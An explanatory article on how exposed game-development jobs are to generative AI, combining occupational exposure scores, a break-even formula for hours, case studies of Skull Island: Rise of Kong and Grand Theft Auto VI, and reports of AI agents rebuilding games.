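# Which game-development jobs are most exposed to advanced AI

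## How games are made and what exposure to AI means

A video game is software that also needs art, sound, writing and rules, so making one brings together people from very different trades. In the early 1980s a single programmer could still write a complete commercial game. By 2023 the most expensive games, which the industry calls AAA, cost more than $200 million and took teams of hundreds years to make. Small independent teams and some lone developers also sell games. On a typical team, artists are the largest group, followed by programmers and then designers. Contractors supply a good deal of the art, code and writing.

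A publisher usually finances the game, sells it and in most cases owns it afterwards. It may own the studio that makes the game, or it may hire a contract studio, which works for a fee and keeps no rights in the game. The publisher pays in instalments as the studio reaches agreed milestones, such as the first playable version. If the game features a film monster or a comic-book hero, the company that owns the character, called the rights holder, licenses it. Whoever pays for the work, who is seldom the person doing it, has the first say over what happens to any hours that AI saves.

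### From idea to release

A game starts as an idea short enough to pitch in a sentence or two. In pre-production, a small team turns it into a plan. The director decides what kind of game it will be and approves or rejects work until release. Producers draw up the schedule and budget, find staff and deal with the publisher. Designers write a document that sets out the rules, setting and features, and they may revise it weekly or even daily. Programmers build rough prototypes to find out whether an idea is fun before the studio spends much money on it. Concept artists draw pictures that settle how characters and places will look before anyone builds them.

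What a designer does is the hardest of these jobs to picture from outside. Liz England, in *The Door Problem*, a blog post of 2014, explained it with a door. Somebody has to decide how big the door is, whether one player standing in the doorway blocks another, whether an enemy larger than a person fits through, and how a player can tell a locked door that will open later from one that never will. That somebody is a designer. The creative director has only said that the game needs doors, and the project manager has put time on the schedule for making them. A gameplay programmer then makes the door open when a player comes near, and an AI programmer makes sure that enemies know whether they can go through it. ("AI" in that job title has an older meaning: the rules that steer computer-controlled characters.)

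Large studios split design further. Systems designers set the rules and numbers that apply across the whole game, such as a sword's price and damage. Level designers build the individual places and challenges, starting with plain placeholder blocks because the layout has to work before artists make the finished art.

Full production begins once the plan is firm and takes up most of the paid hours. 3D artists build each object as a digital model and give it a surface. Animators make the models move, by hand or from the recorded movements of performers. Writers produce the story, dialogue, item descriptions and hints. Actors record the voices and often perform the movements too. Translators put all of the text into other languages and make it fit the space on the screen. Programmers write the code for physics, graphics, networks and menus, along with the in-house tools that designers and artists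 use. The first level takes the longest, sometimes a year out of a three-year project, because the team is still changing its tools and design decisions. Later levels take much less time.

Testers play unfinished versions of a game and write down what breaks. They replay the same sections after every change, since fixing one fault can cause another elsewhere. Their work peaks shortly before release and continues after it. A free-to-play game, which is free to start and earns money from in-game purchases or advertising, needs new material for as long as people play, so some production work continues after release.

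Generative AI (models that produce text, pictures, sound, 3D objects or code on request) is now used in nearly all of these steps. *Generative AI in Game Development* (Ternar, Denisova and colleagues, 2025) reviews ten qualitative studies of how people who make games use and experience it. The tools it covers include code completion inside the game engine (the software that runs a game's graphics and physics), image generators, programs that turn a sentence into a textured 3D model, and synthetic voices with adjustable accents. It also cites a count of games on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, in which at least 7% of all titles disclosed some use of AI for content. About 60% of the disclosed uses involved visual assets. Disclosure is incomplete, so the true share of games using AI is probably higher.

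### Exposure and displacement

Exposure is the share of a job's working time spent on tasks that AI can do or greatly speed up. Displacement is a fall in the paid work available to people in a role because AI does part of it. Public debate often treats exposure as displacement, but a job can be highly exposed without losing paid work. Translators, for example, work almost entirely with text, so they are about as exposed as anyone can be. Suppose AI makes translation cheap, and a studio that used to order four languages now orders twelve. The translators' exposure is the same in both years, but their total paid hours could have risen or fallen.

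Researchers measure exposure by splitting an occupation into tasks and comparing the tasks with what AI can do. Some ask people, or a language model, to judge each task. Others look at what people use AI for. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now uses both kinds of evidence. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, last revised in August 2026, combines three sets of judgements and two sets of usage data into four grades, from low to very high.

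One of the two usage measures comes from Microsoft, and its ranking is the one newspapers quote most freely. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) started from 200,000 anonymised American conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, between January and September 2024. They matched these to O\*NET, a US government database of what each occupation does, using a list of 332 work activities that many occupations share. A language model labelled each conversation twice, once for what the user wanted to get done and once for what the chatbot did. For example, when someone asks for help with a faulty computer, the user's activity is resolving a computer problem and the chatbot's is advising on the use of technology.

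The score for an occupation then comes out in four steps:

1. An activity counts only if it makes up at least 0.05% of the chatbot's use. The share of an occupation's work that passes this test is its coverage.
2. For each activity that counts, a model estimates how often the chatbot completed the task.
3. A further estimate, the scope, is the share of conversations in which the chatbot showed that it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.
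4. For each activity the researchers multiply completion by scope and by a weight for how important the activity is to the occupation, and add up the results. They do this separately for the users' goals and the chatbot's actions, and average the two.

Writers and authors have a coverage of 0.85, a completion rate of 0.84 and a scope of 0.60, giving them a score of 0.45. Only interpreters and translators (0.49) and historians (0.46) score higher. Computer occupations average 0.29. Art and design workers average 0.20, about the same as food and drink servers.

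That last figure looks odd, given that most of the disclosed AI in games is visual. According to an appendix to the paper, animators and graphic designers rank in the top 3% of all occupations on coverage alone, because people constantly asked the chatbot for pictures. It was bad at making them in 2024, and the low completion rate moved these occupations down to the middle of the table. Tomlinson and colleagues note that later tools may do better, and BLS warns that most of its five sources leave out image and video generation. For game artists, then, the ranking is out of date and understates their exposure. The numbers for programmers are also out of date, since they predate most coding agents, which are models that write, run and correct software over many steps with little human help.

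A writer's score of 0.45 means that the chatbot's successful uses overlap with writing more than with, say, drafting or accountancy, not that AI can do 45% of a writer's job. The score's weights come from surveys of how important workers consider each task, which is only a rough stand-in for hours. Tomlinson and colleagues also chose the 0.05% cut-off, and moving it could make either almost nobody or almost everybody in the American workforce appear to have half of their work covered.

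### Why a high score does not predict job loss

People online still shared the list as a prediction of which professions would disappear. Fore (2026), in *Microsoft researchers have revealed the 40 jobs most exposed to AI*, an article for Fortune, reported that professionals were calling the roles "most at risk". Tomlinson replied that the research "does not indicate" that AI "can fully perform any single occupation", and the team published a follow-up note, Microsoft's *Applicability vs. job displacement*.

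The standard example is the cash machine. It automated a core task of bank tellers, but the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Tellers spent less time counting notes and more time dealing with customers. The same may or may not happen to level designers, and the exposure score can't show which, because it measures what AI can do but not demand for the work.

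Later employment figures partly support this. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) matched Microsoft's scores to American employment between 2019 and 2024. Total employment rose by 4.05% in the 38 high-scoring occupations that could be matched, and fell slightly in 35 of the lowest-scoring ones, which are mostly manual. But a few very large occupations dominate the high-scoring total, so it can hide changes in smaller ones. The United States has about 2.9 million customer service representatives and only about 49,000 writers and authors. The figures below are for the occupations closest to game writing and translation, with scores from Tomlinson and colleagues and employment changes from Broady and colleagues.

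| Occupation | Applicability score | Change in US employment, 2019–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | 0.49 | −9% |
| Writers and authors | 0.45 | +4% |
| Technical writers | 0.37 | +9% |
| Proofreaders and copy markers | 0.37 | −33% |
| Editors | 0.37 | −1% |

Technical writers and proofreaders have practically the same score. One occupation grew by a tenth and the other lost a third of its jobs.

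This offers little reassurance to workers in the jobs high on the list. The period includes a pandemic and ends in 2024, when AI tools were far less capable than they are now, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of AI. More recent figures look worse. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported that employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. The 18 include medical secretaries and assistants, a fast-growing category, so employment in the others combined must have fallen by more than 0.2%. Customer service representatives led the losses. A gap of one percentage point over one year could have several causes, but one would expect it if AI had begun to displace workers.

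Another weakness of the BLS grades, which matters particularly for games, is that all five of their sources treat an occupation as a bundle of separate tasks. Many game-development tasks depend on each other. If the height of a jump changes, the level designer has to move every ledge, and then the tester has to start again. Speeding up one task in such a chain may save a lot of time or hardly any, depending on who is waiting for whom.

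### How much more work would keep the hours steady

What exposure scores leave out is demand, and a short calculation shows how much demand a role would need. Take one unit of the role's work, say one finished character model, and set the time it used to take at 1. AI makes a share *s* of that time *g* times faster. The remaining share, 1 − *s*, takes as long as before. Somebody also has to check and repair what the AI produced, which adds *c*. The hours per unit are now

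*h* = (1 − *s*) + *s*/*g* + *c*

When each unit of work takes *h* times as long as it did before, the role's total paid hours stay the same only if the amount of work ordered grows by a factor of 1/*h*. This factor is the break-even growth.

In an example with invented numbers, AI makes the tasks that take up 60% of a modeller's time (*s* = 0.6) four times faster (*g* = 4).

| Checking time *c* | Hours per unit *h* | Break-even growth 1/*h* |
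|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 | 1.82 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.65 | 1.54 |

With no checking, the studio would have to order 82% more models to keep its modellers fully occupied. If it orders 20% more, it needs 6.6 modellers for every ten it needed before. If it orders the same number as before, it needs 5.5.

Time spent checking AI output offsets some of the hours saved, so the unreliability that makes a tool annoying to use also helps keep people employed. In this example, the saving disappears once checking takes 0.45 of the original time. Speed has a limited effect, because even an infinitely fast tool cannot push the break-even growth above 2.5 while 40% of the job stays untouched. It would go higher if *s* rose, meaning that AI took on tasks it could not do before. This is a reason to pay more attention to which tasks AI takes on than to claims about how quickly it does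 them.

If hourly pay stays the same and the tools cost next to nothing, a client who keeps spending the same amount on modelling will get 1/*h* times as many models, and the modellers will keep their hours. Whether a role shrinks therefore depends largely on whether the people paying for it spend the savings on more of the same work, keep the money or spend it on something else. Banks spent the savings from cash machines on more branches. A game publisher might pay for more characters, languages or levels, or might make a cheaper game.

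The formula counts only hours, so its result would not change if a studio replaced three beginners with two experienced people who check AI output all day and kept its total hours the same. It also assumes that each unit stays the same, but a studio might well use the saved time to make each model better.

### Famous names and replaceable games

An IP-attached title (IP stands for intellectual property) is a game sold largely on characters, a world or a name that buyers already know. The term does not imply anything about the game's quality.

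The other term, "replacement level", comes from baseball, where it means the performance a team could expect from a substitute it could sign at any time for about the minimum salary. Analysts measure a player's value by how much he adds above that level. They found comparisons with the league average misleading, because average players are scarce and expensive. By analogy, a replacement-level game is no better than what any available competent studio would have delivered for the same money. Such a game can work properly and arrive on time, but its studio has little to bargain with except price, because the publisher could have got much the same game from someone else.

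Whether a game has a famous name is a separate matter from how much effort went into it. *GoldenEye 007* (1997) relied on the James Bond name and became one of the most admired shooting games of its decade. The many imitations of the table-tennis game *Pong* sold in the 1970s had no characters and were easily replaceable. Famous names and low effort do go together more often than chance would suggest, because extra months of work earn the publisher little if the name attracts buyers regardless of reviews.

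That reasoning suggests that the most exposed work in game making is on competent but unremarkable games that rely on an existing name to sell. The publisher of such a game needs a fixed amount of content by a fixed date, and has no obvious reason to order 1.82 times as much because modelling has become cheaper. The publisher or the rights holder would keep the savings, and the hours of work saved would be lost. This could be wrong, because rights holders may not allow AI to be used on characters they have spent decades protecting, and a game made on a tiny budget may have few hours left to cut.

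The second claim is that taste and imagination do not protect the jobs of artists, designers and writers. Taste here means the ability to judge which of several options is better for the intended audience, and imagination means the ability to produce a worthwhile option that nobody had specified. Even if AI matches these abilities last, as many people in the industry expect, the jobs may still be exposed. For example, a director with good taste who can choose among a hundred generated pictures may need fewer artists.

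## Skull Island: Rise of Kong, a cheap game sold on a famous name

*Skull Island: Rise of Kong* came out on 17 October 2023 for PlayStation, Xbox, Nintendo Switch and PC. The player steers a young King Kong across an island of monsters to avenge his parents. Within days people were calling it the worst game of the year. IguanaBee, a small contract studio in Santiago, Chile, made it without generative AI, so it is an example of how cheap games were made under a famous name before AI could take over much of the work.

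The publisher, GameMill Entertainment of Minnesota, had earlier released games under names such as Frozen, Nerf and Nickelodeon, according to Film Stories' *Skull Island*. The name for this game came from DeVito Artworks, the company behind a set of illustrated novels about Kong's island. The game was the first about King Kong in nearly two decades (Kotaku, 2023).

### One year and at most twenty people

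Most of what outsiders know about the production comes from The Verge's *That bad King Kong game was only in development for a year* (2023), for which current and former IguanaBee developers spoke anonymously. Work began from scratch in June 2022 and had to end on 2 June 2023. The team varied between two and twenty people, so the game must have taken well under 20 person-years of work. Big studios sometimes spend about a year on a game's first level.

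A former employee who had worked on other GameMill projects said the publisher often withheld information about them, so the team had to improvise. The same person said the studio let go of a more experienced colleague because the publisher provided little funding. Crunch, a long stretch of overtime before a deadline, began in February 2023. By the end of that month, one developer on the Kong game was working on "automatic pilot". Many employees would not speak on the record because they feared GameMill would stop hiring the studio.

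This is one side of the story. The article carries no reply from GameMill, and people who have just finished a game that everyone is laughing at have a motive to blame the schedule. Still, IguanaBee had also had only a year for an earlier GameMill title, *Little League World Series Baseball 2022*. And it had shown that it could do better. *What Lies in the Multiverse*, an original puzzle game of 2022, has positive reviews on Steam and won a festival prize for the best Latin American game. (IguanaBee made it together with another studio, so the comparison isn't a clean one.)

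Critics gave the PC version of *Skull Island* an average of 23 out of 100 on Metacritic, a site that combines review scores. IGN's reviewer called the game ugly and full of bugs but complained most that it was boring. In one scene that spread widely online, the game shows a still picture when Kong remembers his past. The game cost $39.99, according to 80 Level's *Developers of Disastrous King Kong Game Explain What Went Wrong* (2023), and some players quoted in TechRadar's *Skull Island* called it a "scam". Push Square (2023) reported that at most 22 people played it at once on Steam on launch day.

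The game was bad but still replacement-level, because another studio with twelve months and a thin budget would probably have made something similar. IguanaBee's staff knew that GameMill did not need their studio in particular.

### Why publishers order such games

GameMill has not explained its reasoning, but it was probably financial. Suppose a publisher keeps $20 from each $40 copy. If another six months of work cost $500,000, the game would have to sell 25,000 extra copies to cover that cost. If most buyers are relatives who recognise Kong on the box and never read reviews, the extra work won't sell that many. A publisher can also license a famous name before development starts, but it finds out whether critics like the game only after spending the whole budget.

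This reasoning is weakest in assuming that quality adds few sales. *Flawless victory!* (Heidenreich, Handrich and Kraemer, 2023) compared the European sales of 351 computer games from 2010 to 2015 with the games' characteristics. Short-term sales were 0.23 standard deviations higher for each standard deviation increase in brand popularity and 0.20 higher for each standard deviation increase in review scores, so good reviews helped nearly as much as a known brand. Production costs made no measurable difference, and neither did having the hero's name in the title.

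The analysis compares games with the same reviews, so if extra spending raised a game's scores, the benefit would be counted under reviews. The result on costs therefore applies only to spending that did not improve reviews, which added no sales. "Quality adds few sales" is wrong as a general rule, but it may still be right for cheap licensed games. The model explains only a fifth of the differences in sales, and an average over 351 games is a poor guide to a game bought as a present.

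A famous name doesn't guarantee many players, as the 22 on Steam suggest, though most copies may have sold on consoles and neither company has published a total. Licensed games have long had this problem. Nintendo World Report relayed a New York Times article that said only one of the previous year's licensed games, *Enter the Matrix*, had reached the American top ten. Other GameMill games have few reviews on Steam, and only 25 to 50% of those are positive, according to Gamepressure's *Criticized King Kong Game Said to be Have Been Made*. A licence seems to bring in a modest number of buyers, which gives the publisher even more reason to keep production cheap.

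Licensed projects appeal to studios because somebody else pays. The Escapist observed that the publisher holds nearly all the power on such projects, but that the work keeps small studios open. IguanaBee's developers said the studio wanted to make original games but could only get funding for licensed ones. After several of those, its portfolio attracted only publishers who wanted more licensed games. Such a studio competes on price and speed, and AI improves both for its rivals too.

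### Who keeps the savings

Neither GameMill nor IguanaBee has published the game's budget, but an invented one shows where the money could go. In it, a licensed game brings in $1.5 million after shops take their share. The contract studio gets $1 million of this, which just covers its costs and an ordinary profit. The publisher keeps $300,000 for marketing, overheads and profit, and pays the rights holder $200,000 for the name. If AI then cuts the cost of production from $1 million to $200,000 and sales stay the same, somebody gains the $800,000 difference.

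If many contract studios have the same tools, they will underbid each other until the price is close to $200,000. The publisher keeps the $800,000, at least on the first game. But when the licence comes up for renewal, rival publishers can hire the same cheap studios and afford to offer more for the name. If enough of them bid, the fee could climb from $200,000 towards $1 million. There are many studios and quite a few publishers, but only one owner of each name, so in the long run the rights holder is in the best position to collect the savings. This depends on the law stopping anyone else from using the character.

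Suppose instead that only one studio can do the job for $200,000 and every rival still needs $1 million. That studio can charge just under $1 million and keep almost all of the saving. Its income is protected by the gap between its costs and those of the next-cheapest competitor. Once a rival can do the work for $500,000, the first studio can keep at most $300,000. A lead from AI tools will probably not last long, since competitors can rent the same models.

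The Californian studio WayForward has a lasting reputation for good licensed games, and a feature in Wireframe describes how it designed *Aliens: Infestation*. The director and lead designer rewatched the 1986 film *Aliens* and noticed that it works like a slasher film, in which the audience grows fond of the soldiers before they start to die. They built the game around that idea, so the player loses squad members permanently when they die. A publisher that wants this kind of thinking can't simply take the lowest bid.

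The rights holder could also make the game in-house. It would spend $200,000 on production and $300,000 on selling the game, and would keep $1 million instead of its former $200,000 fee. That is the same gain as from a perfect bidding war among publishers, but the rights holder now carries the risk of a flop. This is the worst outcome for the contract studio, which also loses its remaining $200,000 of work.

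| Who can make the game for $200,000 | Contract studio is paid | Studio's part of the $800,000 | Publisher's and rights holder's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many contract studios | $200,000 | nothing | $800,000 |
| One studio; the next-cheapest needs $500,000 | up to $500,000 | up to $300,000 | at least $500,000 |
| One studio; the next-cheapest needs $1 million | up to $1 million | up to $800,000 | whatever it can bargain for |
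| The rights holder itself | nothing | nothing | $800,000 |

The developers do worse than the companies in the table. If hours fall in line with costs, even a studio that keeps the whole $800,000 saving needs only a fifth of the labour for this game. The break-even growth is then 5, so publishers would have to order five such games for every one they order now. If $50,000 of the new budget goes on AI tools, only $150,000 is left for people and the figure rises to 6.7. Some of the work would come back if the owners spent their gain on an original game, as IguanaBee's developers would have liked, but only a studio with a lead over its rivals would have a gain to spend.

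A cut of four-fifths would also be hard to achieve with AI. Even a tool that works ten times faster and needs no checking would have to handle 89% of the working time, by the formula for hours in the previous section. But the savings from a smaller cut would be divided in the same way. If production still costs $600,000, competition among studios passes $400,000 to the publisher and the rights holder, and the break-even growth is 1.67.

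Joost van Dreunen, a business professor who writes about games, has reached a similar view without the arithmetic. In January 2026 Google released Project Genie, which generates 3D places that a user can walk around in, and the share prices of several game companies fell sharply. In *Engine failure*, van Dreunen thought investors had overreacted. He expected studios with strong IP, an established audience and creative talent to adapt, and those that rely mainly on technical execution to struggle. This is a forecast, but a studio that makes games with other people's characters, on time and on budget, is close to the kind he expected to struggle.

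### Damage to the name, approvals and extra games

Rights holders may refuse to allow cheap AI production of games with a valuable character, because they have something to lose. Hennig-Thurau, Houston and Heitjans studied 101 film sequels and put a money value on what a known title adds to a sequel and on how the sequel affects DVD sales of the original film. A game could similarly help or hurt the name it borrows.

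The Kong case is not encouraging for anyone who relies on rights holders to protect quality. Joe DeVito, who wrote and illustrated one of the novels, took part in the game's development, and the game was still poor. The Kong name also suffered little visible damage. Five months after the game's release, *Godzilla x Kong: The New Empire*, a film from other companies with rights to the ape, took more than $500 million in cinemas. Fear of damage gives a rights holder a reason to insist on a minimum standard, but AI production may well meet a standard that *Skull Island* did not. Players' dislike of AI itself could do more harm. Van Dreunen mentions a rival to *The Sims* that sold well until players grew annoyed by obviously AI-generated characters and objects.

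Approvals are a more practical constraint, because the owner of a character usually wants to check how it looks, moves and talks. If a game needs ten rounds of approval and each takes two weeks, the studio waits 20 weeks, however quickly it can produce the next batch. If the checking costs $50,000 per game, it adds 5% to a production budget of $1 million, but 25% once that budget falls to $200,000. This limits the savings and keeps some people in work, but they are mostly the rights holder's own brand managers. The contract studio would need only a couple of artists to make the corrections, rather than its whole former team.

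Cheaper production could also lead to more games. Some evidence suggests that the number of licensed games follows their profitability. According to ArtsJournal's *A Video Game Based On That Movie?*, publishers cut back on film tie-ins when buyers began saving their money for the best titles. If each game cost a fifth as much, some of those tie-ins would be profitable again, and minor characters who have never had a game might get one.

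It is unclear whether there would be five times as many games. Rights holders already license names in batches. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #franchises* includes the announcement of a multi-year deal between the toy company Mattel and the publisher Outright Games, which began with three games in a single year. A deal like that would have to start with fifteen games for the developers to keep their hours. Those games would all compete for the same gift money, on online shops that van Dreunen describes as already cluttered.

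A publisher might instead keep spending $1 million and get a much better game. Heidenreich and colleagues' figures suggest this could be profitable, since better reviews increase sales. It would also preserve the jobs. But GameMill could have bought more quality in 2022 too, at the old price, and it chose a one-year schedule.

### Grand Theft Auto VI

*Grand Theft Auto VI*, the latest in a series of crime games, also has a famous name but was expensive to make. It came out on 19 November 2026, after several delays and about 13 years after its predecessor, according to Sophia's *Take-Two lifts annual revenue, profit forecasts as ‘GTA VI’ launch nears* (2026). Its developer, Rockstar Games, which belongs to the publisher Take-Two Interactive, had 4,711 employees in August 2026, according to Begeek's *GTA 6* (2026). In one day, a staff of that size puts in about as many working days as twenty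 people do in a year, which is more than the entire production of *Skull Island* took.

Rockstar has not disclosed what GTA 6 cost to develop. Outside estimates run from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, and Rockstar's head of publishing rejected the higher figure in an interview summarised in GamesRadar+'s *Rockstar still won't reveal the cost of GTA 6 development*. The game scored 99 on Metacritic. Rockstar Games' *Grand Theft Auto VI Shatters Entertainment Box Office Records* (2026) gives the company's own estimate of first-day retail sales, $3.79 billion, and reports 32.5 million copies sold before release. Outside estimates in VGC's *GTA 6 sold around 25 million copies and made $2.36 billion* (2026) were much lower, and nobody has publicly reconciled the two. After a week, the research firm Alinea Analytics estimated sales of 53 million copies and $4.7 billion, according to Takahashi's *GTA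 VI has sold 53M copies after a week* (2026).

About three-fifths of the first week's copies sold before anyone could play the game, based on Rockstar's count combined with Alinea's. So here, too, the name attracted buyers who didn't wait to find out whether the game was good, and far more of them than Kong's did. By the reasoning behind cheap licensed games, Take-Two should have spent far less on making it.

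The difference is that Take-Two owns the *Grand Theft Auto* name, while GameMill only licensed Kong's. *Grand Theft Auto V* sold nearly 235 million copies, and people preordered the sequel largely because they had liked it. A poor game would have lost Take-Two sales of the next one. If GameMill's game did lasting harm to Kong's reputation, others would bear most of it. So a famous name is less of a danger to workers than a client who licenses the name and can get the same work from another studio.

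GamingBolt's *Grand Theft Auto 6 Won’t Have Any Monetization or Use Generative AI* reported in August 2026 that Rockstar also told visiting journalists it had used no generative AI on the game. That choice was for a project that began in the mid-2010s, and it doesn't bind the company on later games. If Rockstar does adopt AI, Take-Two will keep all the savings, because there is no outside contractor whose fee could be cut and no licensor who could charge more. The developers' hours will then depend on whether Take-Two spends the savings on making more content.

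So far, Rockstar has put far more animations into each new game. *Grand Theft Auto V* had 55,000, *Red Dead Redemption 2* (2018) had 300,000 and *Grand Theft Auto VI* has more than 600,000, according to Rockstar figures that the Chinese site 3DM relayed from The New York Times in *R星有良心 《GTA6》纯手工制作不用AI没有微交易* (2026). Begeek reports that Rockstar's workforce almost doubled between 2018 and 2026, roughly in step with the animations. Even with a tool that halved the time each animation takes, Rockstar could keep its animators employed if its next game had 1.2 million animations.

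## Known games rebuilt from prompts

A publisher or rights holder's savings on a licensed game would depend on how much of the game AI can make. In 2023 Keywords Studios, which hires out artists, programmers, testers and translators to other game companies, tried to make a 2D game using only generative AI. The six-month effort, Project Ava, began with a team at the company's studio Electric Square Malta. Kerr (2024) reported in *Keywords tried to make a game using GenAI* that the company found the technology "unable to replace talent". Keywords had to bring in spare staff from seven studios, and according to Sports Illustrated's *Game studio finds making video games with AI doesn’t work*, it will never release the game.

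Keywords makes its money by hiring out people, so it had a commercial interest in this finding. Still, the tools of 2023 were weak. They could produce a picture or a piece of code, but someone had to combine the pieces, run the game and work out what had gone wrong. Coding agents now do much of that work, so Project Ava is a poor guide to 2026.

### Small games in a few hours

In the summer of 2025, four researchers at a seminar in Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, tried to make complete games in a day or less with as little human input as possible. *A Game in a Day*, by Awiszus, Dockhorn and colleagues, describes four games, each made in a few hours. The researchers deliberately chose tools they had no skill in and varied who made the design decisions. The paper gives no costs.

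| Game | Who made the design decisions | Model and software | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Island Genesis*, first version | The model | Claude, PICO-8 | About 2 hours, ten rounds | Playable, at times engaging |
| *Island Genesis*, second version | The model | Claude, Godot | About the same | Much worse |
| Copy of *SuperHotRoids* | The original's developers | GPT-4o, PICO-8 | About 3 hours, 30 queries | Looked similar, but rules and balance needed work |
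| *Webcam Island Builder* | One of the researchers | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pygame | About 1 hour | Did what its designer wanted; no scoring |

PICO-8 is a program for making tiny retro games, with all the code in one file. Godot is a full game engine, with many files per project, and players expect sharper graphics from its games. Anthropic's model Claude proposed the idea for *Island Genesis*, in which the player is a sinking volcanic island that has to save its inhabitants. After each round of human play, Claude listed possible improvements and picked one to implement. The first PICO-8 version ignored the cursor, and ten rounds later the game was fun in places. The same effort in Godot produced a much worse game, and the researchers concluded that larger projects would generally turn out worse.

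*SuperHotRoids* is a space shooter in which time slows down whenever the player isn't using the controls. The researchers picked it because it was recent enough that its code was probably not in the training data of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They gave the model only a description and some screenshots, and it reproduced the main gameplay loop, the menu and the high-score screen.

In March 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a researcher's notes on a harder test. The researcher asked Claude Opus 4.6 to rebuild two popular card games as text-only programs, *Slay the Spire* with just one of its four characters and *Balatro* with just one of its fifteen decks. The AI cost about $20 for the first game and $6 for the second. The human work was writing the specifications, with help from chatbots, and playing each result for about two hours. The researcher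 estimated that programming one of the games by hand to the same standard would take two to eight weeks, though some colleagues thought it would take less time.

Both games were mostly playable. In the *Slay the Spire* copy, the map was hard to follow, many random events were missing and some enemies behaved wrongly. The *Balatro* copy was a second attempt, because the researcher gave up on the first over its clumsy interface. When the researcher then asked for the complete games, with every character and deck, the first run produced a *Slay the Spire* with obvious flaws and an unplayable *Balatro*.

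### Why a known game is easier to make

The $20 figure for *Slay the Spire* doesn't include the work of designing it. Its designers had already spent a long time finding out which cards were fun and how much damage each should do, and the agent reused those decisions. METR's researcher lists this among the features that make the two games especially easy for AI to rebuild. Both games also have exact rules and turn-based play, nearly everything that matters in them appears as text, and fans have documented them in detail online.

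People who know the original game can also spot errors in the copy. In *Slay the Spire*, an enemy called the Time Eater is supposed to end the player's turn after a certain number of cards, but in the copy it didn't. A new game has no original to check against, so a designer has to try both ten cards and fifteen to find out which limit the enemy should have.

*SWE-Game* (2026), a set of test tasks for coding agents, relies on the same advantage. It comes with working reference games. The agents' versions may use different code and names, so a common interface identifies the player object, what each key does and which numbers hold the game's state. The same functional test can then run on any version.

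Licensed games fall between copies of existing games and original games. A studio making a game about a film monster has no finished game to copy, but it knows how the monster looks, what it fights and roughly what players expect from the genre. Whoever commissions a replacement-level licensed game has usually settled most of the big questions by choosing the licence and the genre. The remaining decisions still take time, but there are fewer of them than in an original game.

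### How an agent rebuilt Gradius

Phaser is a framework, a body of ready-made code, for games that run in a web browser. Its makers have built a second version for AI agents, with fewer commands and instructions written for a model to read. Phaser describes how a group of Claude agents used it to rebuild *Gradius*, a space shooter of 1985. The company was about to launch a product based on this, so the account is partly an advertisement, but it is unusually specific about the steps:

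1. An agent reads a brief and looks at screenshots of the original. It then writes a list of the parts that make up the game. For *Gradius* these include a ship that flies freely, scrolling ground that kills on contact, waves of enemies on fixed paths, a meter for buying upgrades, and bosses that change their behaviour during the fight.
2. For each part, the agent searches a library of tested components by what they do, with queries such as "the player shoots spreads of bullets". Other agents write the missing components. Each gets its own small playable test scene, and automatic checks decide whether its mechanics pass.
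3. An agent assembles the whole game and writes the code that connects the components.
4. A person plays it and reports what is wrong.
5. The team removes everything specific to *Gradius* from the new components and adds them to the library.

The agent had no hints about what the library contained, yet it found all five shooter components. Five of the game's nine major systems came from the library, whereas the team had written everything in its first game from scratch. Phaser does not say which version of Claude it used, how long *Gradius* took or what it cost. In the version for customers, a user asks for a game and plays it a few minutes later, with simple retro graphics that the agent draws in code.

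If the nine systems had all taken equally long to write, reuse alone would have cut that part of the work to four-ninths. The break-even growth would be 2.25, before counting any time the agents saved on the other four. Game programmers have always reused code, and commercial engines exist for that purpose, but an agent can find the right piece and fit it into a new game in minutes. A studio that makes one licensed action game after another would benefit more than most, since its games need much the same parts.

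### What automatic checks catch

Checks work when someone can state the right answer in advance. They can confirm that the upgrade meter in *Gradius* returns to the first option after the last, or that a bullet disappears when it hits something. They did not reveal that the landscape moved in jerky steps while the ships glided over it, which Phaser's human player noticed within minutes. Human play was still necessary, but the team added a warning to the component's notes so that later agents would avoid this fault.

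In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a single prompt for a game about thieving raccoons and told it not to ask him anything further. *One-shotting a Raccoon Heist game using Claude Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent wrote the game, ran it in a browser, moved the raccoon with test scripts and looked at screenshots. The agent found that the picture appeared at double size on phones and that an invisible panel on the victory screen was blocking the button for the next level. A human tester might have needed a while to track down these bugs.

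But the game was dull, because a player could collect everything in the yard and then had nothing to do until dawn. None of the agent's tests checked for this problem.

Two days later Willison gave the same prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison found the result much better, with a museum to rob and two captured raccoons to rescue (*Moonlight & Mayhem (Raccoon Heist by Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra)*, 2026). The agent took 52 minutes and cost $23.28 at list prices. It reviewed screenshots of its work but missed that it had given every raccoon a huge black eyeball floating over its head. To get the eyeballs removed, Willison only had to ask why the spheres were there and then type "Fix it".

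In July 2026 METR's researcher returned to the *Slay the Spire* copy and found moderate problems that two hours of play had not revealed. The researcher's general impression was that AI work tends to "look worse and worse upon deeper examination", whereas a first look is a better guide to the quality of a person's work. The checking time *c* in the formula for hours is therefore easy to underestimate. A publisher that likes an AI-made game after an afternoon of play may still have to pay for weeks of testing.

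Larger tests suggest the same. *WebGameBench* (2026), published in May, gave coding agents written specifications for 111 browser games and had an automatic evaluator play the results. The best setup produced a usable game 76.9% of the time and an excellent one 20.2%. In June, *GameCraft-Bench* (2026) gave agents 140 tasks in a real game engine and found that they were consistently better at mechanics than at content and presentation. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026), from August, warns that a program can build without errors and produce a convincing screenshot even though its controls do not work. All three predate that autumn's models, so current agents would probably score higher.

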